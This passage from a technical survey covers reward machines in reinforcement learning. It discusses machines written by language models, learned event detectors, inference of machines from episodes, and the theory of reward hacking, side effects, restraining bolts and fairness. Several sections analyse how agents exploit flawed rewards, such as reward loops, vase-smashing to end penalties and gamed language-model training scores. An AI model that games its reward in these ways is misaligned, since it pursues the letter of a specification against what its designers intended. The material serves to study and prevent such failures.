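In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write reward machines for games and robot tasks. The model receives a description of the environment and the task, with instructions to write a compact machine with intermediate rewards. A critic model checks the draft for unreachable states, missing events, unintended loops and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the first model revises it. Another set of prompts produces the labelling function, as one short Python function per event.

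In one of the simpler games, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. GPT-4o wrote this machine for it:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | has the key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | no longer has the key | $u_0$ | -0.2 |
| $u_1$ | door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_2$ | at the goal | end | 1 |

An agent that drops the key loses the 0.2, so it can't earn more by picking the key up repeatedly. The Python function for "has the key" reads what the agent is carrying from the simulator's internal state. That makes detection exact, but a physical robot has no such record.

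The language model also writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". An embedding model turns the instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent receives instead of an arbitrary token like $u_1$. Instructions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so what the agent learns about blue keys can carry over to red ones. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks solved a third without further training, because the third was made up of steps it had already learned.

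With the generated machines, a deep Q-network almost perfectly solved three long tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid games. In one of them, the agent needs a key to enter the room that holds the next key. Without the machines, the network made no progress on any of the three tasks, even with a bonus for curiosity. A language model that played the games directly made no progress either. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world like Minecraft, the agent needed wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. The learning algorithm PPO mastered the whole sequence with the machine and made minimal progress without it. The machines also raised success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called Meta-World. These results are averages over three runs.

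It is hard to tell from these comparisons how much exposing the machine helped. The learning agents without a machine got no reward for completing a stage, and more frequent rewards can speed up learning even if the agent doesn't know where they come from.

### Intermediate rewards or knowledge of the stage?

Creus Castanyer and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment. They trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a family of grid games with changing rules, and varied what the agent received.

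| What the agent received | Result as the number of tasks grew |
|---|---|
| neither the machine's rewards nor its state | failed |
| the embedded instruction for the current machine state | learned a little, but soon got worse |
| the machine's rewards | learned several tasks, but with difficulty |
| both | kept a high success rate, even with ten tasks |

The intermediate rewards therefore helped more than the state information alone, but the agent needed both to do well. The agent may also use the instruction to identify which of the ten tasks it is doing, so some of the instruction's benefit may be unrelated to remembering earlier stages.

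Unlike CRM, none of the four agents used the machine's transitions to replay experience. The experiment shows that better reward numbers and the current machine state can help a lot by themselves, but it is unknown how much the rest of the machine would have added.

### Detectors learned from recordings

*ARM-FM* gets its labels from the simulator. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* instead trains neural networks to detect events, using a limited set of labelled recordings. The agent then trains on new tasks without any outside reward, by running the reward machine on the detectors' output and learning from the resulting rewards.

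The harder of the two test environments has a robot arm, two drawers and three boxes. The researchers operated the arm by hand to make 350 recordings, none of which involves more than one box. An arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so an agent starting from scratch would hardly ever see the machine change state.

The solution is to estimate how close the agent is to causing each event. For every event, the program learns two value functions from the recordings, one for making the event true and one for making it false. Each gives a number between 0 and 1. If a transition requires two events at once, the program takes the lower of their values, and if either event is enough, it takes the higher. It then combines this closeness, $V_\varphi(s)$, with the reward $r$ for the transition and the value $v(u')$ of the machine state that follows:

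$$V(s,u) \approx \max_{\langle u,u',\varphi,r\rangle} V_\varphi(s)\,\big(r + \gamma\, v(u')\big)$$

The maximum is over all transitions out of $u$, each with its condition $\varphi$. The values $v(u')$ come from a version of Camacho and colleagues' value iteration on the machine. Suppose the only transition requires "red" and "triangle", gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If the agent's closeness to red is 0.8 and its closeness to a triangle is 0.5, the value is 0.5. The program uses these values as potentials for reward shaping, so the agent earns extra reward for getting closer.

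The estimate can be badly wrong. An agent between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, but the nearest red triangle may be on the other side of the grid.

For the robot arm, the table compares average returns over five runs with the best recording. All three agents had the same reward machine and saw its current state.

| Task | Best recording | Shaping with closeness | Shaping by machine state only | No shaping |
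|---|---|---|---|---|
| hold up the red box for as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| pick up the red, blue and green boxes in turn | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the machine state did not help agents that never triggered the first event. The agent with closeness estimates picked up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed that sequence.

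The researchers also trained a network to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly from the recordings. With the robot arm, agents learned to score well according to this network while earning little or none of the true reward. Detecting individual events was easier to learn from so few recordings, perhaps because every recording shows events occurring or not occurring, while few show a complete task.

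The method still relies on people to write the function that labels the recordings and, in the main experiments, to design the reward machines. In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3 model translated written descriptions of the grid tasks into reward machines.

### Asking a vision model about each image

In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) replaced most of the labelling with questions to Gemma 4, a general-purpose vision-language model. In a grid game, for instance, the model receives an image and outputs whether the agent is standing on a red object. A small neural network then learns to imitate the answers, because running the large model at every step would take too much computation.

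Some answers are wrong, so the program keeps a probability for each machine state. Li and colleagues' independent update, described earlier, does this from the predicted events alone. The version in *RM-VLM* also considers how often the detector is wrong about each event and which events can occur together. Let $L$ be the true set of events and $\tilde L$ the set that the detector reports. The probability of moving from $u$ to $u'$ and getting the report $\tilde L$ is

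$$C[u,u',\tilde L] = \sum_{L:\;\delta_u(u,L)=u'} P(L\mid u)\,P(\tilde L\mid L)$$

The new probability of $u'$ is then proportional to the sum of these terms over all the previous machine states, each weighted by its old probability:

$$\tilde u_t(u') \propto \sum_u \tilde u_{t-1}(u)\; C[u,u',\tilde L]$$

Parac, Ardon and colleagues work through an example in a grid of 64 cells with six objects, where the task is to reach a red one. Every object has a colour and a shape, so "red" can't be true without "circle" or "triangle". Suppose the detector reports a true event 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If it reports only "red", the agent could be on an empty cell and "red" a false alarm, or the agent could be on a red object whose shape the detector missed. The first is much more likely because most cells are empty, so the probability that the agent has reached red is only 6%. If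 the detector reports both "red" and "circle", the probability is 84%. A program that took every label as true would mark the task as finished in both cases.

This update still treats errors at different steps as independent. If the detector reports "red" and nothing else ten times in a row because it keeps making the same mistake, the probability of having reached red rises from 6% to about 47%, assuming the program expects the same events in both machine states. This is the repeated-digging problem from Li and colleagues' gold task, though it develops more slowly here.

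At each step, the agent receives a shaping reward plus the change in its estimated total reward so far, which is calculated from these probabilities. It doesn't receive the true reward during training, but the method needs some recordings with true labels to estimate the detector's error rates.

#### Success rates

In the main experiments, agents learned from fixed sets of recordings. One comparison method imitated the recorded behaviour, one used the vision model to estimate how far the task had progressed, and one used it to check whether the whole task was complete. The table gives success rates for a simulated robot arm, averaged over five runs. The methods in the last three columns use reward machines.

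| Task | Best method without a machine | Trusting each label | *RM-VLM* update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open the drawer and the window | 73% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| close both and lock them | 10% | 16% | 53% | 97% |
| put the cube in the drawer | 6% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 2% | 53% | 73% | 72% |

In the grid, agents with reward machines scored between 95% and 100%, and the other methods never exceeded 34%. In a three-dimensional room where the agent had to collect objects, agents with reward machines scored 56% to 93%, and those without scored 15% to 44%. The vision model made few mistakes in these two environments, so treating each of its labels as correct worked about as well as keeping the probabilities.

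For the robot arm, the probability update's advantage over trusting each label came partly from its machines, which had extra states for facts such as "unlocked" that help to rule out impossible events. The agents that trusted each label had simpler machines.

The weakest result, on closing and locking, reflects both the labels and the learning algorithm. The vision model correctly judged whether the window was fully open in only 59% of images, fewer than the 64% it would have gotten right by always answering "no". But a different learning algorithm reached 92% on this task with rewards from the same labels.

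Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained all these agents with machines, events and event probabilities that experts had written. In a separate experiment, they tested how well Gemma 4 could write these, so the agents' success rates don't measure the whole process from a sentence to a trained agent.

### Inferring a machine that predicts what comes next

A program can also infer a reward machine from episodes, without a description of the task. A machine chosen only to reproduce the observed rewards may not give the agent the memory it needs. In the cookie world described earlier, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie reproduces the rewards exactly, but it doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button that makes the cookie appear.

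In 2019, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the machine for its ability to predict what the agent will observe. They call a reward machine perfect if its state $x_t$ at step $t$ summarises everything in the past that matters for the next observation and reward. To someone who knows $x_t$, the current observation and the agent's action, the rest of the history is then no further help in predicting either of them.

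They prove that an optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. But testing this condition for many candidate machines would be slow, especially with images, so their method uses only the labels and checks which labels can follow which.

For each machine state $u$ and current label $l$, let $N_{u,l}$ be the set of labels that came next somewhere in the recorded episodes. The search looks for the machine with the lowest total

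$$\sum_{\text{all steps}} \log |N_{x_t,\,l_t}|$$

A step adds 0 if only one label could have followed, and more if several could.

#### The search on three short episodes

Suppose there are only two rooms, one with the button and one where cookies appear. There are four labels:

- **b**: the agent is in the button room.
- **p**: the agent has just pressed the button.
- **e**: the agent has entered the other room and found it empty.
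- **c**: the agent has entered the other room and eaten a cookie.

The program has recorded two episodes, "b e b e b" and "b p b c b e", and may use up to three machine states. In these episodes, **p**, **e** and **c** are always followed by **b**, so only the steps after **b** are uncertain.

With one machine state, **b** can be followed by **e**, **p** or **c**. This happens at five steps, so the total is $5 \log 3 = 5.49$.

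A machine with two states can move to $u_1$ when the agent presses the button and back to $u_0$ when it eats the cookie. In $u_1$, **b** is always followed by **c**, which adds nothing to the total. In $u_0$, either **e** or **p** can follow, which adds $\log 2$ at each of four steps, so the total falls to $4 \log 2 = 2.77$.

A three-state machine can do better still. It also moves to $u_1$ when the agent presses the button, but after the agent's first visit to the other room it goes to $u_2$ and stays there. In both episodes, every **b** after that visit is followed by **e**. Only the first step of each episode remains uncertain, so the total is $2 \log 2 = 1.39$.

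The search therefore selects the third machine, which is based on a coincidence. The agent hadn't yet pressed the button after visiting the other room. When it does so in a third episode, "b e b p b c b p", the machine is in $u_2$, a state in which **p** had never followed **b**. The prediction fails, so the program adds the new episode and searches again.

| Machine | Total for two episodes | Total for three episodes |
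|---|---|---|
| one state | 5.49 | 9.89 |
| two states, which track whether a cookie is waiting | 2.77 | 4.85 |
| three states, which track whether the agent has visited the other room | 1.39 | 7.57 |

The two-state machine now has a lower total than the other two, and no machine with up to three states has a lower total than it does. The program fills in the rewards separately, by averaging the observed rewards for each machine state and label. Here that gives 1 for eating a cookie and 0 for everything else.

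#### At full size

Real problems have too many possible machines to check them all. Toro Icarte and colleagues use Tabu search, which starts from a random machine and evaluates every machine that differs from it by one transition. It moves to the best of these, even if it is worse than the current machine, and never returns to a machine it has already used. The agent first acts at random for 200,000 steps to collect episodes. Whenever a new search finds a better machine, the agent discards its policy and starts learning again.

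They tested this in the cookie world, the earlier symbol world, and a world with two locked doors and two keys. Agents with inferred machines behaved close to optimally in the first two. Four standard algorithms made little progress in any of the worlds, although all received the labels, three had recurrent memory, and the fourth saw the last ten observations. The published curves show the best runs of the standard algorithms but the median run of the new method, so the comparison favoured the standard algorithms. In the world with two keys, replaying experience across machine states, as in QRM, produced a considerably better policy than using the machine only as memory.

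The method can miss a useful machine. In an example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a force pulls the agent downwards until the agent presses a button. Pressing the button changes how likely each movement is, but not which labels can follow a given label. A machine that records whether the button has been pressed therefore has no better total than one that ignores it, so the search does not favour it.

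### Inferring a machine from its rewards

When the agent can see the whole environment, it needs memory only for the reward, so fitting the machine to the rewards makes more sense. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent acts on its current guess at the machine until an episode gives rewards that the guess did not predict. The program stores that episode as a counterexample and infers the smallest machine consistent with all the counterexamples so far.

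In the coffee errand, suppose the first guess is a one-state machine that always gives 0. The agent happens to visit the coffee cell and then the office, and receives rewards of 0 and then 1. The smallest machine that fits has one state and gives 1 for entering the office. Later the agent enters the office without coffee and receives 0. No one-state machine fits both episodes, so the program adds a second state, which the machine enters when the agent gets coffee.

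Both of these methods need a labelling function. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, infer the detector together with the machine. A neural network looks at the environment state and gives a probability $\tilde p_j$ for each of several symbols, which play the role of events. For each symbol $j$, a table $T_j$ holds the probabilities of moving between machine states. Another table, $R$, holds the probability of each possible reward in each machine state. At every step, the program updates the probabilities of the machine states, $\tilde q$, and predicts the reward:

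$$\tilde q_t = \sum_j \tilde p_j \,(\tilde q_{t-1} T_j), \qquad \tilde r_t = \tilde q_t R$$

The whole calculation is smooth, so training can adjust the network and both tables at once to make the predicted rewards match the observed ones. Another setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the result behaves more like an ordinary reward machine. The agent receives $\tilde q_t$ along with the environment state.

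Dewidar and Umili tested this method on tasks that involved visiting objects in a grid, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding others. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, most clearly when there were objects to avoid. Visiting a forbidden object brings an immediate penalty, which gives the program frequent evidence about the machine. Allowing the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. However, the program was given the number of symbols, five, in advance, and a designer often wouldn't know this number for a new environment.

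### What has anyone checked?

Researchers often describe inferred and generated machines as interpretable. An inferred machine summarises the rewards the agent has seen, which may not be what the designer wanted. If the agent is also rewarded for tea when the designer did not intend it, an accurate machine will have a transition for tea.

Even an accurate summary can leave out something the designer cared about. In the coffee errand, breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The two-state machine above ignores decorations but still fits these episodes, because the agent never has a chance to deliver coffee afterwards. Someone reading the machine would conclude that decorations don't matter.

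A further obstacle to understanding Dewidar and Umili's machines is that their symbols have no names, so a person would have to work out what "symbol 3" means by looking at the images that trigger it. Dewidar and Umili report training rewards, which measure how useful the machine is to the agent but not whether a person can understand it.

A generated machine has names for its events, but it represents a language model's reading of a sentence, which may be wrong. Creus Castanyer and colleagues list what people did for each of seven groups of tasks, and in three of them a person had to intervene. One machine had no transition for an agent that dropped its key, and another gave too few intermediate rewards. In the robot-arm tasks, agents grasped the object and then failed to move it, so a person rescaled the rewards.

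For 1,000 further tasks in XLand-MiniGrid, nobody corrected the machines, and another language model, Qwen3-30B, scored them. Larger models wrote correct machines and detectors more often. Qwen3-30B belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest generators. Comparing its scores with human verdicts on even a small sample would have shown how far to trust them.

People didn't catch every mistake either. The robot-arm machine gives 0.2 when the gripper comes near the object and 0.4 when it grasps it. If the gripper lets go, the agent loses 0.4 and the machine returns to its first state. Each round of approaching, grasping and letting go therefore earns 0.2. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that none of their machines has a loop with a positive total, and their argument that the machines preserve the optimal policy depends on this. Completing the task earns 2.9 from the machine,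 so fifteen rounds of the loop would earn more, leaving aside discounting and the environment's own reward. The trained agents often succeeded anyway, but a simple search of the machine's graph would find such a loop.

The printed machine for mining a diamond has a different error. Its transitions go from wood to stone to iron to diamond, but the rewards for the last three are assigned to transitions that don't exist, so the machine gives a reward only for wood. This may be a copying mistake in the paper, since the agent did learn the whole sequence.

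Names can also hide mistakes in the detectors from someone who reads only the machine. In one of the MiniGrid tasks, the function for "entered the goal room" checks whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns of the grid, and a code comment by GPT-4o describes this as an "example check".

Parac, Ardon and colleagues made the most systematic check of machines written by a language model. Experts wrote a machine for each of 12 tasks, Gemma 4 wrote ten for each, and software compared Gemma's machines with the experts' on sequences of up to 15 steps. Of the 120 generated machines, 114 were equivalent to the experts' versions. The other six were malformed, for example because two transitions applied at once. Software can detect such errors without an expert's version.

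In a related test, Gemma 4 received the experts' list of events. It got all 120 machines right when it wrote a small machine for each independent part of a task and software combined them. When it wrote the whole machine at once, it got 87 right and failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps can happen in several orders.

Most designers won't have an expert's machine to compare with. They could generate several machines from the same sentence and list of events, then have software find sequences of events that the machines reward differently. A person could then judge a few specific cases, which is easier than approving a whole machine. This wouldn't reveal an error that all the machines share.

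## Does a readable reward bring the specified goal closer to the intended one?

A reward machine can pass every check of its graph and still reward something its designer didn't want. In reward hacking, an agent exploits this gap between the specified reward and the intended goal. How much a readable format helps depends partly on how closely the reward has to match the goal.

### When is a specified reward safe to maximise?

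Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the specified reward with a "true" reward that captures everything the designer cares about. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{spec}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{spec}}(\pi) > J_{\text{spec}}(\pi')$$

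A specified reward is hackable if switching from some policy $\pi'$ to another policy $\pi$ raises the agent's score but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward is unhackable, meaning that no improvement in the score can reduce the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the specified reward is 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer those two rooms clean. If the specified reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never cleans it.

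Even this fails when behaviour can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days in ten. The first robot has a higher specified return (1 against 0.9) but a lower true return (1 against 1.9).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment where the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two Markovian rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The argument is short if the agent can choose between policies at random at the start and then stick to its choice. It starts with one policy that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. If no such policies exist, the rewards are already hackable. Varying the probability of choosing the best policy gives a scale from worst to best. Some other policy might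 be as good as the 60% mixture under the specified reward but only as good as the 40% mixture under the true reward. The specified reward then ranks it above the 50% mixture and the true reward ranks it below, so the rewards are hackable. To avoid this, every policy must have the same place on the scale under both rewards, which means the rewards rank all policies identically.

The theorem also covers reward machines if another reward machine could express the intended goal, because running the two machines side by side makes both rewards Markovian over the combined states. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't help either. Some limited sets of policies do allow exceptions, as with the robot that never acts at random.

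They concede that their definition of an unhackable reward is arguably too strict, because it counts tiny differences and policies that no learner would find. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable under this definition because solving climate change would score badly on it, although people would value that outcome. The robot is very unlikely to do this while learning to wash dishes. A reward machine will therefore almost always be hackable in this sense, and the practical question is whether its format helps people find the mismatches that a trained agent would act on.

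### Showing the machine leaves the optimum where it was

Exposing the reward machine to the agent changes how fast it learns but doesn't correct a wrongly specified goal. The best policies depend on the environment, the labelling function, the machine and the discount factor, not on how much of the machine the learning program uses. With tabular learning and enough exploration, the baseline and CRM both converge to an optimal policy for the same product process. If the machine rewards delivering tea when the designer wanted coffee, both agents learn to deliver tea, and CRM probably learns it sooner.

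An agent that sees neither the machine nor its current state may behave differently because it lacks the memory the task requires. It still has the same goal, and with enough memory of its own it would have the same optimum. Two agents can also learn different policies if several are equally good. For example, if two routes to the office are equally long and one passes through a vase that the machine ignores, which one each agent learns depends on chance.

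In three situations, what the program does with the machine can affect the final behaviour:

- **Hierarchical learning.** HRM can settle on a worse policy, such as always using the nearer coffee station. This departure from the specified optimum has no tendency to bring the agent closer to what the designer wanted.
- **Mistaken machine states.** An agent that is wrong about its progress can learn to do the wrong thing even when the machine is right, like the car that reversed through a red light.
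- **Learning that stops early.** Real training runs always stop at some point. After 30 million steps, the baseline running robot still moved no better than at random, so a loophole in its reward would have gone unnoticed. The robot trained with CRM was competent enough to find one.

Toro Icarte and colleagues write that reward machines "in general do not address" the problem of side effects that a designer forgot to penalise and other unintended ways to collect reward.

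### Three places where the goals can come apart

A mistake can be in the machine's graph, in its vocabulary of events, or in the detectors that report those events. The table gives an example of each for the coffee errand, with a reward of 1 per delivery and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Mistake | Intended behaviour | Return | Behaviour with a higher return | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph: a delivery sends the machine back to its first state instead of ending the task | deliver one coffee, in 10 steps | 0.39 | deliver a coffee every 10 steps, for ever | 0.59 |
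| Vocabulary: there is no event for breaking a decoration | walk round the decoration, in 12 steps | 0.31 | walk through it, in 8 steps | 0.48 |
| Detectors: the coffee detector also fires at the tea machine | deliver coffee, in 10 steps | 0.39 | deliver tea, in 7 steps | 0.53 |

The endless deliveries earn $0.9^9$ for the first coffee, and each later one is worth $0.9^{10}$ times as much as the one before, which gives

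$$\frac{0.9^9}{1 - 0.9^{10}} \approx 0.59$$

This mistake is visible in the diagram, where an arrow with a reward of 1 leads back to the start. The search for cycles described earlier would list this cycle for the designer to judge.

The missing event is much harder to notice. The machine specifies "coffee, then office", every state is reachable, and no cycle gives a reward. Comparing it with a second machine that uses the same events would not reveal the omission, because none of those events distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of detail in the scores that developers use to train language models, which can be the same for a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

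Adding an event for vases fixes only the problem with vases. The robot might also wake someone up or leave a fire door open. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) calls this a version of the "frame problem", because each action can have many effects and it is impractical to penalise all the bad ones explicitly.

The faulty detector is the tea-machine error described earlier, which a designer can find only by testing the detector or checking the deliveries.

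*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) classifies mistakes by what is wrong rather than where the mistake is. The designer may give the right considerations the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for a consideration, or measure it over too small an area. The experiments used nine deliberately flawed rewards, and Skalse and colleagues count five that led to reward hacking.

A wrong weight can be visible and still be hard to recognise as a mistake. Suppose the designer remembers the vase and sets a penalty of 0.2 for breaking it, but lets the task continue. The robot would break it on the fourth step of the short route, so the return for that route falls to $0.48 - 0.2 \times 0.9^3 = 0.33$, which is still more than the 0.31 for walking round. The penalty has to exceed about 0.23 to protect the vase, and that threshold depends on the lengths of the two routes, which don't appear in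 the machine.

### Prohibitions and repairs

In the original coffee machine, breaking a decoration ends the task, so the designer doesn't have to calculate what a vase is worth. The route through the vase earns 0, and any successful route is better, however long it is. Prohibitions are one of the clearest ways the format helps, because they are easy to write and easy to find in the graph.

The vase rule works only if continuing the task has a higher return than stopping. Some designers, including Varricchione and colleagues, encourage speed by giving a reward of $-1$ per step until the agent reaches the goal. If a designer combines this with the vase rule, delivering the coffee in 12 steps has a return of $-7.2$, while smashing the vase on the fourth step ends the penalties and has a return of $-3.4$. The best policy is then to smash the nearest vase. Each rule looks sensible alone, and a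 reader has to consider both together to see the problem. An extra penalty of just over 5 for breaking the vase would fix this example, but the designer would then have to choose weights again.

A mistake in the graph is usually simple to repair once somebody has found it. To fix the endless deliveries, the designer redirects one arrow to a terminal state, and a colleague can review that single change. A reward function that a neural network learned from human preferences has no comparable part to edit. Designers can correct it with more data, but it is harder to know what else the new data will change.

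A small change to the machine can still have large effects on behaviour, because the value of each step depends on what follows it. The designer therefore has to retrain the agent and check it again. If the program has stored its past steps with their events, an off-policy learner can reuse them with the corrected machine, because the new rewards can be computed from those events. If the correction adds an event that wasn't recorded, the learner can reuse the stored steps only if they contain enough detail to detect that event afterwards.

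### Rules from a second author

The person who builds a robot may not be the one who knows what it must avoid. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) separates the two roles. The name comes from Star Wars, where owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to limit what it does.

In their version, the robot has its own sensors and reward. The bolt has different sensors and a set of temporal-logic formulas, each with a reward for satisfying it. Software turns the formulas into automata. At each step, the bolt updates the automata from its own readings, then sends the robot the automata's current states and any extra reward. The robot never receives the bolt's readings or the formulas. In reward-machine terms, it gets the machine's state and the rewards, but not the machine or the labels.

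One example is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. It has the locations of the items and people, and earns a reward for each delivery, so on its own it would learn to bring one item to someone by the shortest path. The bolt adds a rule that everyone should get exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors should get no alcohol. The robot can't perceive anyone's age and keeps no record of who has received what, but the bolt tracks both. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute.

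Another example uses the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent observes only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt monitors the bricks and requires the agent to clear the columns from left to right. De Giacomo and colleagues attached the same bolt to two agents, one that could only move the paddle and one that could also shoot at the bricks. Both learned to follow the rule, in different ways.

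A building manager could attach a bolt with a vase detector to the coffee robot without knowing how the robot works inside. This would fill one gap in the vocabulary after the designer had finished the robot, but somebody would still have to think of vases, and the detector would have to work.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy from its own sensors and the states of the automata. The proof assumes that the bolt's current readings would not improve predictions of what happens next if both of these are already known. This assumption is reasonable in the party simulation, because each guest has a fixed seat and the robot can learn which seat must not get alcohol. If a child and an adult swapped seats from one evening to the next, a robot that sees only positions could not tell whom to serve.

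Even an optimal policy may break the rules. The bolt influences the robot only through rewards, so whoever sets it up has to know roughly how large the robot's own rewards are. If the bolt's rewards are too small, the best policy is to ignore them, just as the penalty of 0.2 failed to protect the vase. De Giacomo and colleagues say they don't guarantee obedience during training or afterwards, since a rule may require something the robot can't do. Formally verifying that the final policy obeys the rule would require a model of how the robot's actions affect what the bolt measures, which their learning method doesn't need.

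### Side effects that nobody listed

A designer can also try to cover unlisted harms with a general term in the reward. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, base this term on how well others can get on with their own tasks after the agent has finished. The group includes three of the researchers who introduced reward machines. If the agent's task ends in environment state $s'$, its reward for the last step becomes

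$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's original reward. Each $V$ is a possible value function for another person or program. It gives the return they can expect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability of that value function. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and the others' expected returns, respectively. Before the last step, the agent receives only $\alpha_1 r_1$.

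If someone will later want the vase, breaking it lowers $V(s')$, even though the designer never defined an event for a broken vase. A variant replaces $V(s')$ with the smaller of $V(s')$ and the value at the start. The agent then loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing by making them better off, which is closer to the ordinary idea of avoiding side effects.

In one experiment, two agents acted at the same time, so the learning agent instead received a share of the other's reward at each step. Both had to make a box in a factory that needs a key, and there was only one key. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the learning agent's behaviour depended on $\alpha_2$ as follows:

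| $\alpha_2$ | Learned behaviour | Own reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | -24 | -123 | -147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on the way out | -25 | -33 | -58 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | -33 | -25 | -58 |

The learning agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. It loses 8 by letting the other agent go first and spares that agent a loss of 8, which is why that change happens at exactly $\alpha_2 = 1$. A very small weight therefore prevents most of the harm, and a larger one only moves the loss from one agent to the other.

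Larger weights can also cause harm. In another example, an agent chooses between a short path through someone's garden and a longer one around it. With no weight on the owner, the agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes around. With a weight of 10, it pays 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

The method spares the designer from listing every harmful event, but someone has to supply the value functions. If none of them reflects the vase, the agent will still break it. Alamdari and colleagues say they don't address how to obtain realistic value functions. They also note that people's rewards may be on different scales, and that an agent can sometimes put off the penalty for a bad outcome by never finishing its task.

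A general reward machine could include such a term, but the diagram would show only the function's name, so a reader would have to examine the value functions to check the reward.

### Fairness that depends on history

Some of what a designer wants depends on the past as well as the present. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sending 80,000 vaccines to countries A and B over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each. Under either plan, both countries end up with 40,000, but the first plan leaves B with nothing for the first two months.

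A designer could score the plans each month by the total of the country that has received less so far:

| End of month | Block plan | Even plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Sum of scores | 60,000 | 100,000 |

The plans score the same if the designer checks only at the end, or if the monthly score is the total number of vaccines delivered to the two countries. So whether the reward reflects the unfairness depends on what the designer measures and when. This is a moral choice, though a reward machine can make it visible.

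To compute such a score, the agent needs a memory of who has received what. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if two conditions hold. The record of how everyone is doing must have finitely many possible values, and the histories that lead to each value must form a regular language, which is the same limit that applies to reward machines.

Their learning method, FairQCM, adapts CRM by replaying each step as if the memory had held other values. In one test, a doughnut shop bakes one doughnut per step and the agent gives it to one of five customers. If that customer isn't at the counter, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward for the step is 0. Otherwise the reward is the sum of $\log(n_i + 1)$ over the customers, where $n_i$ is the number of doughnuts customer $i$ has had. A customer's first doughnut raises this sum by 0.69 and the tenth by only 0.10,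 so sharing the doughnuts out gives a higher reward. FairQCM achieved higher scores than an agent with the same memory but no replay. It also did better in a lending simulation, where the agent had to give similar numbers of loans to two groups while making a profit of at least 10%.

In these tests, exposing the memory's structure helped the agent reach a goal that people might care about, but it did so by speeding up learning after the researchers had decided what counted as fair. FairQCM would have been just as effective at pursuing equal numbers of loans if a bank thought that was the wrong measure.

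Long-running systems need some way to limit the memory. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight. For example, if each doughnut a customer has had loses a tenth of its weight per step, the weighted count can never exceed 10, however long the system runs. But the agent also gradually forgets old unfairness, and a designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

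### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these methods take the reward they end up with as the definition of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the agent instead treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. The designer chose the reward with certain environments in mind, so it is good evidence of what they wanted in those environments but poor evidence of what they wanted in others.

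They describe each reward by a list of weights on features of the agent's path, such as the number of steps on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights the designer really wants, and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. The model assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

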